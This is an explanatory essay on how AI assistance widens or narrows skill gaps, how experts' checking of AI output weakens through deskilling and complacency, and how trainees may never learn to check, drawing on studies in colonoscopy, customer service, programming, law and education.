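Weaker and stronger business owners asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic ones, such as cutting prices and advertising more. Stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

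Knowledge of the business helps an owner judge advice to cut prices. Suppose a shopkeeper buys a bag of flour for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. If she cuts the price by 10%, her profit on each bag drops from 20 shillings to 10, so she has to sell twice as many bags to make the same profit. An owner who knows her costs and her customers can see that sales are unlikely to double, while one who doesn't may consider only the fact that lower prices attract buyers.

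Sales figures may not correct her mistake either, because they depend on much besides the AI's advice.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap. The researchers had planned in advance to compare stronger and weaker businesses, but their analysis of which advice people followed was exploratory. Owners of thriving businesses may also have had more money to carry out good suggestions. The owners reported their own revenue and profit.

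To reconcile these experiments, *Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes that AI narrows gaps when it supplies expertise that weaker users lack or when its output is reliably good, and that it does harm when users have to decide for themselves what to accept. The first claim fits the evidence better than the second, because the customer support agents were also free to ignore the AI. Judging its suggestions badly would have done little harm because most of them were good.

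### The arithmetic of the gap

A simple formula can produce both leveling and its reversal. If the AI is right with probability a, a worker's accuracy is

a·R + (1 − a)·W

where R is her accuracy when the AI is right and W is her accuracy when it is wrong. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the gap between very experienced and inexperienced radiologists was 2.6 points for R (82.3% against 79.7%) and 25.7 points for W (45.5% against 19.8%). The overall gap is therefore

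2.6·a + 25.7·(1 − a)

| AI right | Very experienced | Inexperienced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.3% | 79.7% | 2.6 points |
| 90% | 78.6% | 73.7% | 4.9 points |
| 70% | 71.3% | 61.7% | 9.5 points |

For every ten-point drop in the AI's accuracy, the gap grows by about 2.3 points. These are experimental figures and not forecasts of clinical practice. The formula also assumes that R and W don't change with the AI's error rate, although W may be lower when errors are rare.

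Whether AI narrows the gap depends on how these figures compare with the gap when nobody uses AI. Suppose very experienced radiologists working alone would be 10 points more accurate than inexperienced ones. Setting the formula equal to 10 gives a = 0.68, so the AI would narrow the gap if it were right more than 68% of the time and widen it if it were right less often. If the gap without AI were 5 points, the AI would have to be right more than about 90% of the time to narrow it.

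AI widens the gap between weaker and stronger workers only if it makes enough mistakes and those mistakes hurt the weaker workers more. In the writing experiment, nearly all of ChatGPT's output was usable. In Kenya, much of the AI's advice was unsuitable for the particular business, and the weaker owners were worse at ignoring the unsuitable advice.

A narrower gap doesn't mean anyone is better off. A worker gains from AI only if *a*·*R* + (1 − *a*)·*W* is higher than her accuracy without it. In the brand case, the researchers had set *a* close to zero, and consultants with AI did worse on average. If every consultant had copied GPT-4's answer, all of them would have been wrong, and there would have been no gap between them.

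### What an average gain can hide

The average effect in Kenya was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out. An average gain can also hide losses. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the Chinese retailer Alibaba randomly gave about half of 5,940 new customer service agents an AI that diagnosed problems and proposed solutions. Customers' ratings rose by an average of 0.04 points on a five-point scale. But access to the AI raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points for the fifth of agents who started with the lowest ratings, and lowered them by an estimated 0.28 points for the fifth who started with the highest.

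Regression to the mean may have inflated the figures for these two groups. Among the weakest agents who had AI, ratings rose by a total of 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect, so the estimate seems to make no allowance for agents who were only recovering from a bad month. Regression to the mean could also exaggerate the best agents' decline, but their customers came back with the same problem slightly more often, which is separate evidence that their service got worse.

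Bad advice doesn't seem to explain that decline, since the best agents used the AI less than the weakest did and its diagnoses were about as good for both groups. Ni and colleagues think the AI disrupted the best agents' routine, which would mean that experts can lose from AI even when it doesn't mislead them. When these agents used it, they left each customer for longer to work in other chats, replied more slowly, and had more customers return within ten minutes.

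The best agents were also no better than the weakest at telling which suggestions were probably wrong. They used 19.7% of suggestions that matched the type of problem they later recorded and 15.5% of those that didn't, while the weakest agents used 40.4% and 37.0%. All of these agents had less than a year's experience in the job, so even the best may not have been experts in the way the neonatal nurses were.

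Average gains can also hide losses on particular tasks. Suppose AI raises a team's accuracy by 5 points on 900 routine tasks and lowers it by 19 points on 100 difficult ones, which is about the size of the drop in the brand case. The team gets 45 more routine tasks right and 19 more difficult ones wrong, a net gain of 26 correct tasks in a trial that counts them all equally. But if a mistake on a difficult task does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as one on a routine task, the team is worse off with AI.

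### Why a beginner can't see where the AI is weak

Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of what AI does well a "jagged frontier" because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. People usually judge a colleague's limits from the colleague's other work. For example, someone who can write a good market analysis can usually make sense of a set of interview notes too. This inference is much less safe with AI because its strengths don't go together the way a person's do.

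Beginners also often don't know what makes a task difficult. In the brand case, the spreadsheet looked sufficient, and a consultant had to suspect that the interviews could change how to read it. Someone who doesn't suspect this will think she has given the AI an easy question, and she can't tell otherwise from the answer's fluency or her earlier successes with AI. If AI has just helped her with 18 tasks about shoes, she has good reason to trust it with another shoe task, but much less reason to trust it with the brand question.

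*AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the economic evidence, concludes from the same experiment that even experienced professionals often failed to recognise when AI would mislead them. Most of the consultants were early in their careers, though, so senior ones might have done better. The tasks AI gets wrong also change with each new model, so what an expert learned about last year's AI may now be wrong.

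Knowing the subject may also matter less than knowing how to question the AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either AI or traditional resources. AI raised performance on average. Neither university grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained, but skill at getting useful answers from the AI, and at filtering and verifying them, did. People with little of this skill gained little or even did worse. But the participants were teaching themselves the subject, so perhaps none knew enough at the start for prior knowledge to matter much. Verifying an answer also takes some understanding of it, which they may have picked up as they studied.

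### Deciding who uses AI on which tasks

Managers can find more of the boundary than a beginner can, because they can test the AI on old work. For each kind of task, a manager can give the AI about 50 finished cases whose right answers are known and count how many it gets right. If the true rate is 90%, the standard error is about 4 points, which is small enough to distinguish that AI from one that is right 70% of the time, but not from one that is right 95% of the time. The cases should include some where the obvious reading of the material is wrong, as in the brand case.

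The other question is who can check the answers. A beginner can check a spreadsheet formula against known totals or look up whether a court case exists, but can't check a strategy recommendation in either way. Answering both questions gives a rough rule for assigning work.

| | Beginner can check the answer | Only an expert can check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI usually right | Anyone can use AI | Beginners use AI, and an expert reviews a sample |
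| AI often wrong, or nobody has tested it | Beginners use AI if they check every answer | An expert does the work or reviews every answer |

The formula for the gap shows that an expert's time is more useful on tasks where the AI is wrong more often. Suppose an expert can take on only 100 tasks, and the accuracy figures from the mammography experiment apply. She will get about 4 more tasks right than a beginner would if the AI is right 95% of the time, and nearly 10 more if it is right 70% of the time.

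Even so, she would get about 29 of those 100 wrong. If experts do better without AI on some kind of task, as the consultants did on the brand case, the manager should have them work without it or reach their own answer before looking at the AI's. An expert reviewer who starts by reading a persuasive but wrong memo may miss the mistake.

Managers can also limit what beginners see. The customer support system did this by making no suggestion on unfamiliar topics. Anand and Idan found that giving people maps of the main concepts made their results vary less. David Holtz, one of the researchers on the Kenyan study, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches can help people use AI advice.

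After introducing AI, a manager should record whether the work was right separately from how well it reads, and compare weaker and stronger staff, as two groups, with their own earlier results. A small team's figures will be noisy, but the manager can still spot a large drop in one group that is hidden in the average. Strong performers need this feedback as much as beginners do. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, the most skilled agents followed the AI's suggestions more closely over time, even though doing so made their conversations slightly worse.

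## How experts' checking weakens as they rely on AI

An expert who caught 44% of an AI's errors in January may catch fewer by December, even if the errors are no harder to spot. She may have lost some of her skill because the AI now does the work that kept it up (deskilling). She may still have the skill but use it less because the AI is usually right (complacency). Or she may miss errors because they have become rare, and people often overlook rare things even when looking for them.

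A lower catch rate doesn't show which of these has happened, but a manager could find out with a few tests. The manager could first give the expert a colleague's work to check without AI, and tell her that it contains many errors. If she catches fewer than she used to, she has lost skill. If she does as well as ever, the manager can give her another batch in which errors are rare. A drop on that batch would be due to rarity. If she does well on both batches but badly on the AI's work, the likely explanation is complacency.

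### Unused skills and machines that seldom fail

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described both deskilling and complacency among people who run industrial plants. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may be a beginner again, because the ability to time adjustments precisely fades with disuse. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. People also develop knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked, so experts whose work is taken over by an AI lose outcome feedback as well.

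The same operator has to step in when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs more skill than usual.

People become complacent about a system that has worked well for a long time and don't watch it closely. Bainbridge cites studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep up their visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Having reviewers tick "checked" on a form probably has the same weakness.

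### Why rare errors get through

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. At those rates, people would miss 35 targets in 1,000 images in the first case and only 3 in the second, even though they were over four times as likely to miss each one. A person checking a very accurate AI may similarly have fewer errors to catch but a lower chance of catching each one.

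*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists three possible reasons why people miss more targets when targets are rare. They may stop searching sooner, want more evidence before they call something a target, or pay less attention to things that look like one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most misses to wandering attention.

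The effect is hard to remove. Becker and colleagues report that it persisted when researchers filmed people as they searched, made them wait before answering, or used an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Radiologists and airport security officers are also prone to it. But nearly all of this research is about finding an object in an image, so the size of the effect may differ for a task like comparing a lawyer's brief with a court decision.

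### The colonoscopy study in Poland

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

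| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had between 8 and 39 years' experience. After AI was introduced, their detection rate without it fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the AI on, their detection rate was no higher than before.

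Budzyń and colleagues say this could affect how we read trials of AI in colonoscopy. Comparing only the last two rows would suggest that AI raised detection by about 3 points. If using AI had made the doctors in earlier trials worse without it, some of the benefit measured in those trials could reflect that decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this explanation is hard to support without knowing whether those doctors had already used AI.

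Differences between the patients in the two periods also give reason to doubt that AI caused the drop in Poland. Patients seen after the AI arrived were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and doctors found adenomas in 15% of patients under 60 compared with 36% of those aged 60 or over. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised detection. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they adjusted for age only by whether a patient was under 60, so the remaining age differences could still explain some of it.

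The doctors were also much busier. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from the waiting list. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that tiredness or lack of time could explain the result. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, as regression to the mean would predict.

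If AI did cause the drop, the rarity of adenomas doesn't explain it well, because the doctors were finding them in more than a fifth of patients. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study that Zhou describes gives this explanation some support, because people's eyes travelled less over the colonoscopy video when AI was marking growths. Doctors who get used to waiting for AI's marks may also search less when they work without it.

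The study measured how well doctors find growths, not how well they check the AI's marks. But when the AI misses a growth, the doctor can correct the error only by finding the growth herself.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

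| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. The margins of error make a drop as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, although that estimate is uncertain.

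Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. The results could also differ for other reasons. The experienced Norwegians found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and never relied on it much. The less experienced ones were still learning, and nearly two years of practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

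A Japanese study counts more strongly against the idea that alternating between AI and unassisted work causes a decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection rates in the rooms without AI did not fall, and doctors who had started with high rates continued to improve. The study covered 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Improvement from three years of practice could have hidden a loss here too. The Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring how doctors perform without AI, but not to expect a 6-point drop elsewhere. Sánchez, whose October 2026 review covered the Polish study but not these two, also concluded that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting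 such effects are.

### Accountants who lost their software

Skills can also fade for years without anyone noticing. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish company that had used a program for more than a decade to handle depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over several years. Finnish companies may record different amounts of depreciation in their accounts and tax returns, but they must keep track of the difference. The program tracked it automatically and filled in the tax forms. It was ordinary software, not AI in today's sense.

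The accountants trusted the program for good reasons. The supplier kept it up to date, and neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about its reports. It also included explanations of what it was doing, but the accountants rarely read them. They got little out of training on changes in tax law because they knew the program would handle the changes.

In 2015 the company replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to people. The accountants had to say which features they needed, but they didn't know everything the old program had done. The new system left out one step, allocating the depreciation differences, as a "luxury feature". Nobody noticed for about a year, until the balance sheet figures didn't match.

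Forgetting that a step exists weakens checking more than forgetting how to do it. An accountant who has forgotten how to do a calculation can still see that it needs doing and look up the method. If she has forgotten that the calculation is needed at all, she won't notice when an AI leaves it out.

The accountants did recover. They studied the regulations, copied the old program's forms into spreadsheets, wrote manuals together, took courses, and paid the old supplier for advice on the hardest cases. The study relies on only three people who had used both systems, and nobody tested their skills before or after the change. One had never done the work by hand, so she had no skill to lose, and trainees now face the same problem with AI. The missing allocations are stronger evidence than the interviews because the omission was visible in the company's accounts.

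### When failing vigilance looks like a better AI

Experts can't tell from their own review records whether their checking has weakened. When an expert flags fewer errors, the AI may have improved or she may have become less careful. The same is true of the programmers who came to approve more of coding agents' work. An expert who uses her flags to estimate an AI's error rate can therefore mistake her own weaker checking for an improvement in the AI.

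Suppose she measured her rates a year ago and found a catch rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The AI is still wrong 10% of the time, but her catch rate has dropped to 25%. Out of 1,000 answers, she now flags 25 of the 100 wrong ones and 90 of the 900 right ones, or 115 in all. She puts this into the error-rate formula with her old rates:

(0.115 − 0.10) / (0.44 − 0.10) = 0.044

She concludes that the AI is wrong only 4.4% of the time and that its error rate has fallen by more than half. If the error rate really had fallen that much and she still caught 44% of errors, she would also have flagged about 115 answers, so she can't tell from her count whether the AI has improved or she is catching a smaller share of its errors.

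| Her real catch rate | Answers flagged, out of 1,000 | Estimated error rate | Errors she thinks she accepted | Errors she accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 134 | 10% | 56 | 56 |
| 35% | 125 | 7.4% | 41 | 65 |
| 25% | 115 | 4.4% | 25 | 75 |
| 15% | 105 | 1.5% | 8 | 85 |
| 10% | 100 | 0% | 0 | 90 |

As she accepts more errors, she thinks she is accepting fewer, so the AI seems to be improving. That could lead her to check even less. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), a later case study of accounting, describes a similar loop in which relying on automation makes people complacent, so they assess its output less carefully and do less to maintain their own competence. They and their managers may not notice the loss.

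Sometimes the formula produces an impossible result, which shows that her old rates are out of date. If she becomes less careful about everything, her false-alarm rate may also fall, say to 5%. She will then flag only 70 answers, and the formula will give an error rate of about −9%. At her old rates, she would have flagged about 100 answers even if the AI had made no mistakes.

### Keeping up the ability to check

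Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". The main candidates are regular work without AI, seeded errors, and having experts form their own view before seeing the AI's.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. This should help most against lost skill, and it also lets managers measure the loss. But the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it arrived, so if AI did cause their decline, that much unaided work did not prevent it. Unaided work may help more if the expert finds out how well she did. At Zhou's hospital, for example, a quality programme reports each doctor's detection rates and inspection times and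 helps those with low rates to improve.

Seeded errors should help more with rare errors and complacency. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. In another round, the students also saw 50 extra displays and were shown the right answer after each of these. For about half the students, all 50 contained a T, which raised the overall share with a T from 10% to 25%. For the others, 25 of the 50 contained one. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones, with no clear rise in false alarms.

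In a later experiment the students looked for both T and O, and improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the extra displays. Adding invented cases to a legal brief may therefore do little to help a lawyer notice real cases that are misstated. The extra targets appear to have worked by making targets seem more common, and Becker and colleagues found that the feedback probably didn't help.

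Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets. The only one that worked was adding short periods in which targets were common and searchers received feedback, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

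Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Airports avoid this loss of trust by telling officers immediately when a threat they have spotted was a projected image. A manager who seeds errors in AI output can likewise reveal each one as soon as the reviewer has decided, which also keeps the false answer from reaching anyone else. Seeding also keeps the catch rate up to date. If reviewers caught 44% of 100 seeded errors in January and 25% of another 100 in December, the fall would be nearly three times its standard error, and so unlikely to be due to chance.

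Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer makes the expert do the task herself each time, so it should protect her skill as well as her attention. It also gives her a picture of the case, which a reviewer who starts from the AI's answer lacks. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would similarly arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. But there is little evidence that this remedy works. Sánchez describes it as good practice but notes that nobody has shown an effect on patients. In the skin-disease study by Xu and colleagues, people who diagnosed first ended up about as accurate as those who saw the AI's answer first.

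It also takes much of the time the AI was supposed to save, so an expert might do it only for a random sample of cases. In colonoscopy it isn't possible while the AI is marking growths during the examination.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Some lost skills are no longer needed. Lenharo notes that satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way. Most accept the trade-off. Surgeons now remove most gallbladders by keyhole surgery, and few would go back to making a large incision just to stay in practice. Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that letting go of obsolete skills is necessary to get the benefits of automation, but that losing essential ones is a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough.

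Surgeons face a similar problem, because they may have to switch to a large incision when a keyhole operation runs into difficulty. Like the plant operator's manual control, the older technique is rarely needed, but the need is urgent when it arises.

An expert who is supposed to catch an AI's mistakes needs the skill to do so, even if she never does the task alone. If a hospital counts on doctors to find the growths that an AI misses, the doctors must stay able to find growths themselves. If tests show that the doctors' checks don't improve the AI's results, the hospital can stop relying on those checks, but it still needs a plan for days when the AI is unavailable. It might have a few people do enough unaided work to keep the skill, so that it has a backup, as the Finnish accountants had in their old supplier.

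The accountants' manager was frustrated that the company had dropped the program, because profit margins were thin and the manual work took so much time. But he also thought his staff were now better able to tell when a figure made no sense.

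## Trainees who never learn to check

The Finnish accountant who had never calculated depreciation by hand had no old skill to recover. Researchers in medical education call it never-skilling when trainees fail to acquire an ability because AI did the work that would have taught it. *AI In Dental Education* applies the term only to students who finish training without learning to reason through a case on their own, however well or poorly they use AI.

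When experts lose a skill, someone can measure the loss, as the Polish hospitals could by comparing doctors' detection rates before and after AI arrived. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier rate, so her record shows no decline. She may not notice the gap herself because of the double curse, in which she lacks the knowledge she would need to see it. Her work with AI may also look good. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores on logic puzzles with AI help overstated how well they did later without it. Those who had asked for help then solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

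Cottingham (2026) reports that Nan Liu's research team uses "never-skilling" to mean more than failing to learn diagnosis. A trainee may also never learn when to check an AI's output, or may stop noticing when she is unsure.

### How mistakes teach people to check

Suppose a trainee radiologist reports an aneurysm, and her supervisor points out that a thin artery leaves the tip of the bulge, which makes it an infundibulum. Besides the right answer, the trainee learns that this kind of bulge can fool her and which detail to look for. She will need both lessons when an AI marks a similar bulge. Hundreds of such cases give her the known outcomes that an expert draws on.

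| Step in training | What it teaches a future checker | What changes if the AI answers first |
|---|---|---|
| She attempts the case | What to look for | She reads an answer before she has looked |
| She makes a mistake | Which wrong answers seem right | She makes fewer mistakes of her own |
| Her supervisor corrects it | Which detail would have shown the mistake | The supervisor corrects the AI's reasoning, not hers |
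| She tries another case | How reliable that detail is | She may see more cases but decides fewer |

AI doesn't have to remove any of these steps. A trainee can write down her own diagnosis, then ask the AI for its diagnosis and reasons. But if she starts from the AI's answer, she makes no attempt of her own, and her supervisor can't find out what mistakes she would have made.

### Programmers learning a new library

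In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 programmers in an experiment run through Anthropic's fellowship programme. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Trio lets a program do several things at once, such as download several files. Half of the programmers had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

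The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who hadn't averaged 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, but everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

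The gap was largest on questions about diagnosing faulty code, the skill closest to checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI did better on these because they had made more mistakes. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors, and the median programmer with AI ran into one. Some errors taught people how Trio works. For example, a beginner might write the first of these lines when she needs the second:

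```python
nursery.start_soon(fetch(record))
nursery.start_soon(fetch, record)
```

The first line calls `fetch` immediately and passes the result to Trio. Trio needs the function itself so that it can control when the function runs, so it stops with an error message. A programmer who works out why will probably recognise the same mistake in someone else's code. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison by type of question was exploratory, and the researchers didn't assign people to make more or fewer errors.

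The programmers were new to Trio, but more than half had at least seven years' coding experience. Never-skilling can therefore affect experienced people who take on something unfamiliar. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes the same point about doctors, who may have long experience but know little about a particular condition. But the experiment lasted about an hour, and the researchers paid participants a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible. People who expected to use Trio in their jobs might have tried harder to learn it.

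### Six ways of using the same assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| What they did with the AI | People | Quiz score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
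| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the first three averaged about 33%. Those who asked the AI to fix errors took the longest and learned the least. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so effort that involves no thinking doesn't seem to help.

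These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Perhaps the better programmers preferred to ask about concepts and would have done well anyway. This could make the differences between ways of using AI look larger than they are, but it can't explain why the AI group as a whole did worse, because the researchers assigned access at random.

The AI users noticed that they had learned less. They rated their learning lower than the others did, and one wrote of "a lot of gaps" in their understanding. But they gave these ratings and comments after the quiz, which had just shown them what they didn't know. At work, a programmer whose AI-written code runs correctly may never take such a quiz.

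### Law students who started with AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, April 2026) reports a different result from an experiment at the University of Minnesota. The researchers gave about 100 second- and third-year law students four tasks on one legal problem about restrictions on personal property that can bind later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the paper, describes the tasks.

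| Task | Time limit | AI-first group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | AI | No AI |
| Answer six closed-book questions | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's situation | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Revise the memo about the client | 20 minutes | AI | AI |

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the summary did 50% to 70% better work than the others and finished sooner. These students did no worse on the closed-book questions and wrote better memos about the client when nobody had AI, although the researchers had predicted that using it for the summary would leave them understanding the law less well.

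In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz concludes that AI helped students understand the rule and that this understanding carried over to the client memo. He bases this on the fact that the AI group's advantage on the memo disappears once the analysis accounts for the quality of each student's summary. But students could look at their summaries while writing the memo, so those who had used AI may have done better partly because they had better notes. Accounting for the quality of the summary can't separate better notes from better understanding. The closed-book questions are a cleaner test of what students had learned. They showed no harm from AI, though six questions could easily be too few to detect a small effect.

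Time pressure is another possible explanation. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader objected that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the sources and write a memo without AI. One of the researchers replied that the sources ran to only 12 pages, that they had tested the time limit beforehand, and that the comparison group used 69 minutes on average. But an average that close to the limit probably means many people in the group ran short of time. The researcher also said that they meant time to be a factor, as it is in legal practice, and that they didn't know how long students spent reading.

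When everyone revised their client memos with AI, the weaker memos got better and the stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz suspects that tired students with 20 minutes left let the AI change careful wording and didn't notice the loss of precision. Regression to the mean could also explain some of this pattern, but the experiment had no group that revised without AI to show how much.

The law students also used AI differently from most of the programmers who learned little. The researchers told the students to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions. The students had completed at least a year of law school, so they already knew how to read a court decision. Schwarcz bans AI in his first-year classes because he thinks students have to develop that skill before they can use AI well. He acknowledges that there is no evidence yet on how years of AI use affect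 lawyers' skills.

### Help that teaches and help that replaces practice

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), the best-known school experiment, found that AI could raise Turkish high school students' mathematics marks during practice and lower them in a test. According to PsyPost, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. Some practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints without the answer, and some without AI.

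KQED reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI but scored 17% worse on the test that followed. Those with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. The tutor avoided the harm, but the gain in practice did not carry over to the test. Students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, and a teacher who saw only their practice marks would have made the same mistake.

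Later studies are more mixed. In a November 2026 Stanford review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found 52 studies that could test cause and effect, 42 of them about AI for students. Students tended to learn better when they used AI to understand material than when they had it produce their work, but neither use helped consistently.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) is among the more encouraging studies. In it, 211 American undergraduates had to learn an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay. Those with AI scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and some of the gain remained a week later. Excluding students who broke the test rules gives estimates between 0.15 and 0.27. Students who used AI mainly for explanations kept more of their gains than those who used it to draft the essay. But AI didn't change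 how much students thought they knew, so students can also underestimate their learning.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes another set of trials, with 1,222 people, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Like the programmers, these participants chose how to use the AI, so part of the contrast may reflect differences between the people rather than how they used it.

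Walker and colleagues avoid some of this problem by comparing two kinds of homework on an online mathematics platform. They report that after ChatGPT's release, students began to spend less time on written problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which were harder to enter. In supervised tests, students also did worse on written problems relative to those with graphs. The researchers couldn't see who had used AI, but a general decline in effort wouldn't explain the difference between the two kinds of problem.

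Giving students the answer can sometimes help them learn. In an experiment with 199 college students, also in the Stanford review, those who got the correct answer and an explanation straight away learned more than those who first got encouragement and hints. The answers may have helped because the AI was giving feedback on work the students had already done, so it could correct their mistakes without taking the place of their own attempt.

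The law students fit this account, since the AI summarised the rule but they had to apply it themselves. So do the programmers who asked about concepts and then wrote their own code. A useful test for any training programme is whether the trainee still makes the decisions she will later have to check. Finished work doesn't show this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site, points out that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output after learning very different amounts. Its results are consistent with the idea that AI-free contests select programmers who had used AI to support their practice over those who had used it to avoid practising.

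### What medical schools could do

On 14 October 2026, *JAMA* published an article by Jesse Burk-Rafel and Robert Wachter that warns of never-skilling among young doctors. According to a Greek news report, Skai.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), the article proposes that doctors train both with and without AI and learn to check its suggestions about diagnosis and treatment. *Flight rules for clinical AI* goes further and suggests that trainees should perhaps not use AI in patient care until they have basic clinical competence. *Tool or Teammate?* (Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) also discusses protecting time for practice without AI.

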